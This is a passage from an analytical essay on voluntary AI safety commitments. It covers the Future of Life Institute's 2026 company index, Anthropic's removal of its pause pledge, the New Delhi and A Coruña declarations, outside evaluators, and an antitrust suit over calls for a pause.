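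Those scores are low partly because the study holds AI companies to the standards of aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. The findings on wording are more worrying. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has broken such a promise, and the declaration on armed drones had the same problem. The study covers only what companies wrote down, and some may do more or less in practice.

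Two studies compared companies that signed the EU code with companies that did not. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), signatories scored 11.2 points higher. The researchers still thought the policy had had minimal effect, because the code appeared halfway through their work and the fines were not yet enforceable. *MÖVE* (2026), an assessment of 39 models for the German public sector, found a gap of only 1.3 points (27.6 against 26.3). Signatories documented the use of their models better, but non-signatories did better on training data and computing power, plausibly because more of them release their weights openly and have to document both. Both studies predate August 2026, the start date for enforcing the fines, so they cannot show whether the threat of fines has changed anything.

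The newest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The table lists each company's score, out of 4.3, and its record on the three newer codes.

| Company | G7 questionnaire | EU code | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | Score |
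|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answered | Signed | Signed | Published | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Answered | Signed | Signed | Published | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Answered | Signed | Signed | Published | 2.01 |
| Meta | No answer | Declined | Signed | Published | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No answer | No public position | Signed | None | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No answer | No public position | Not signed | None | 0.87 |
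| xAI | No answer | Safety chapter only | Signed | Published | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No answer | No public position | Not signed | None | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No answer | Signed | Signed | None | 0.33 |

The three companies that took part in all of the codes have the highest scores in the index. Among the other six, signing a code does not predict a company's score well. Mistral signed the EU code and the Seoul commitments but finished last, while Meta refused to sign the EU code and finished fourth. The index also counts participation in these codes, which should raise the signatories' scores slightly.

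The table probably underrates the Chinese companies, because voluntary pledges are less common in China, where national rules carry immediate force and companies often follow draft standards early. The institute also campaigns on AI safety, in addition to grading companies. When it released the index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades are the experts' judgements and depend heavily on what companies chose to disclose.

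### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing a model's development and release if the model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

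Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it said it could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models had come out. Second, it blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, it said that no company could achieve some of the stricter safeguards alone, citing a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

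Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In the assurance game described earlier, a player who expects the others to carry on does better by carrying on too.

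Anthropic's earlier promise was weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published with the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the earlier versions of the policy. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause.

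Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it put in place at reasonable cost. It dropped promises about safeguards it had not yet built, which would have been much more expensive. In return, it promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as public but not binding, and a risk report every three to six months.

Critics replied that the pledge had been useful even if Anthropic never had to act on it. Williams and Freund argue that it made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to the company's reputation. They think a report that admits to a high risk but defends the release would provoke much less public reaction than breaking the pledge. They also fault the company for letting people believe that the pledge was firm. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the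 revision as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, liked the risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which standards slip too gradually for anyone to object (Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*).

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to accept the revision, arguing that admitting real constraints is better than leaving in place a promise one would not honour. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it offers less to anyone who had relied on the promise, and the revision gives outsiders a reason to discount the next one.

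One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. Anthropic did not start this trend. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had reported that several companies measured their risks relative to those of competitors and that some commitments had weakened over time.

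Something similar happened under the missile code, when Russia stopped sending launch notices and pointed to members that sent none. Russia's dispute with the other members ran for years, but Anthropic moved faster, issuing three further versions of its policy by the end of May 2026. A company that writes its own code can change it without anyone's consent. Anthropic has also signed the Seoul commitments, and its new policy is hard to reconcile with the clause on not developing or deploying a model whose risks it cannot control. However, signatories set their own thresholds, so a breach would be difficult to prove.

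### Why did Washington and Beijing sign in New Delhi?

In February 2026 the United States and China declined to endorse the military AI text at A Coruña, but about two weeks later they endorsed a civilian one in New Delhi. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 states as endorsers of the New Delhi declaration, including Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, as well as the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. Early press counts were slightly lower, such as the 86 countries in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

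The declaration imposes no specific duties, and its short text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" other schemes, including a charter on wider access to AI and a shared collection of security tools.

At a civilian summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

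| Text | Subject | What it contains | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (February 2025) | Civilian AI | Broad priorities, including coordination on international governance | Refused | Endorsed | Refused |
| A Coruña (February 2026) | Military AI | Practical measures such as legal reviews | Refused | Refused | Endorsed |
| New Delhi (February 2026) | Civilian AI | Recognition of voluntary schemes | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

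How much a text commits states to do explains China's choices in the table better than whether the text is civilian or military. China mostly signed the civilian texts and refused the military ones, but by most accounts it endorsed the vague military text at The Hague in 2023 and refused the more practical ones that followed. The sponsor mattered little in New Delhi, where China signed a declaration drafted by India, a rival with which it has a disputed border.

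Whether a text covers civilian or military AI cannot explain the American choices either, because Washington refused the civilian text in Paris. The content of the texts explains those choices fairly well. The Paris statement called for coordination in international governance, whereas the New Delhi declaration never mentions governance and refers to national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures". At the New Delhi summit, the American delegation warned against centralised global control of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. American diplomats had made a similar objection to the UN resolution on military AI a few months earlier.

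Who sponsored each text may still explain the American decisions. The United States refused two texts from European hosts and accepted one from India while it was quarrelling with Europe over other matters. India's role as co-chair of the Paris summit counts slightly against this theory, as do the reasons the Americans gave. A European text that left out governance would be a better test.

Britain's record is harder to explain. It said the Paris statement lacked practical clarity, but that complaint applies at least as well to the New Delhi declaration, which it signed. It may have refused to sign in Paris because it wanted to stay close to the United States, but it later endorsed the A Coruña text even though the United States did not.

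The Indian text has about twice as many state endorsers as the Spanish one but commits them to almost nothing. Fortune (2026) described the week in New Delhi as producing a lot of investment and fewer binding commitments. The 45 endorsements of the more demanding Spanish text are probably better evidence of how governments will treat AI.

### Has one dispute crowded out the rest?

Copyright was an obvious part of the EU code for AI companies to object to, because they train their models on other people's work. xAI called the copyright rules an overreach and signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. The EU had divided its code into chapters, much as the drafters of the CCW divided the convention into protocols, so a company could reject one part and still sign the rest. Meta rejected the whole code, citing legal uncertainty and measures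 beyond the scope of the AI Act, so copyright alone does not explain its refusal.

Catastrophic risk lost ground at the AI summits, and commercial promotion seems to be the reason. As Chesterman recounts, the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about safety. By 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed their safety institutes, and the Paris summit had replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Many of those who attended described Paris as a trade show for AI. People who worry about present harms, such as discrimination, have argued for years with people who worry about future catastrophes, but there is little sign that this argument displaced safety.

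The companies' own frameworks are narrow, which recalls the neglect of cluster munitions. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks concentrate on a few well-known dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that most companies make almost no commitments to find unknown ones. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called this focus out of touch with actual risks, including death. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they link to chatbots. However, the Seoul commitments called for frameworks on severe risks, so the frameworks would probably have been narrow even if biological weapons had received less attention.

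The pause clause came closest to overshadowing the rest of a text. Much of the reaction to Anthropic's new policy concerned the deletion of this clause, although the policy also introduced regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review. Williams and Freund say their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because of the pause, but that they warmed to the policy after studying the rest. Anthropic had already adopted the policy, so the dispute could not block it, whereas the Red Cross in New Delhi in 1957 needed governments to act on its draft.

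### What governments can do to companies

Governments have already turned some of the companies' promises into law. Stelling and colleagues report that California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The state passed this law in 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first framework. In the arms trade, a treaty came into force 17 years after a code was proposed.

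Türkiye and other governments accepted principles on autonomous weapons while trying to stop them from becoming a treaty. Anthropic, by contrast, says that one of the original aims of its policy was to influence later laws. A law can suit a careful company because it also binds competitors.

The prospect of fines also gives companies a reason to promise less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic meets its statutory duties with a separate compliance framework. Breaking its voluntary policy may therefore carry no legal penalty, and a $1 million fine is small for a company of that size.

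A government can also stop a product outright. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. No outside body could have given the Pentagon such an order about its targeting software. Chesterman writes that governments have great power over companies and markets, but that a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it, and that regulators depend on those companies for much of what they know.

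### What outside evaluators can see

Companies can let outsiders examine their models before release, which armed forces almost never do with a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US government's AI safety institute direct access to their models. The EU code goes further by requiring its signatories to undergo outside evaluation. Elsewhere, companies choose whether to take part and keep considerable control over the terms through their contracts, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out.

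This control can weaken the results. In late 2025 Stelling and colleagues found no promise in any of the twelve frameworks to let evaluators publish without interference. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their evaluators, and that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. But the terms can improve. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

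### When an agreement between rivals may be illegal

Companies that agree to limit a product may be breaking competition law, a risk governments don't face when they agree to limit a weapon. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development.

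The lawsuit's claims are unproven, but they challenge the condition that the companies have set for a slowdown or pause. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they would support one. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depend on several leading developers in the United States and China stopping together, on terms that each can verify. To assure one another that they would all stop, the companies would have to discuss when to hold back their products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one.

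A law that imposed the same pause on every developer would avoid the problem, because competitors would not need to make an agreement with each other. But an American law could not bind developers in China. A pause that covered both countries would require Washington and Beijing to trust each other to observe it, as they would have to with limits on a weapon.
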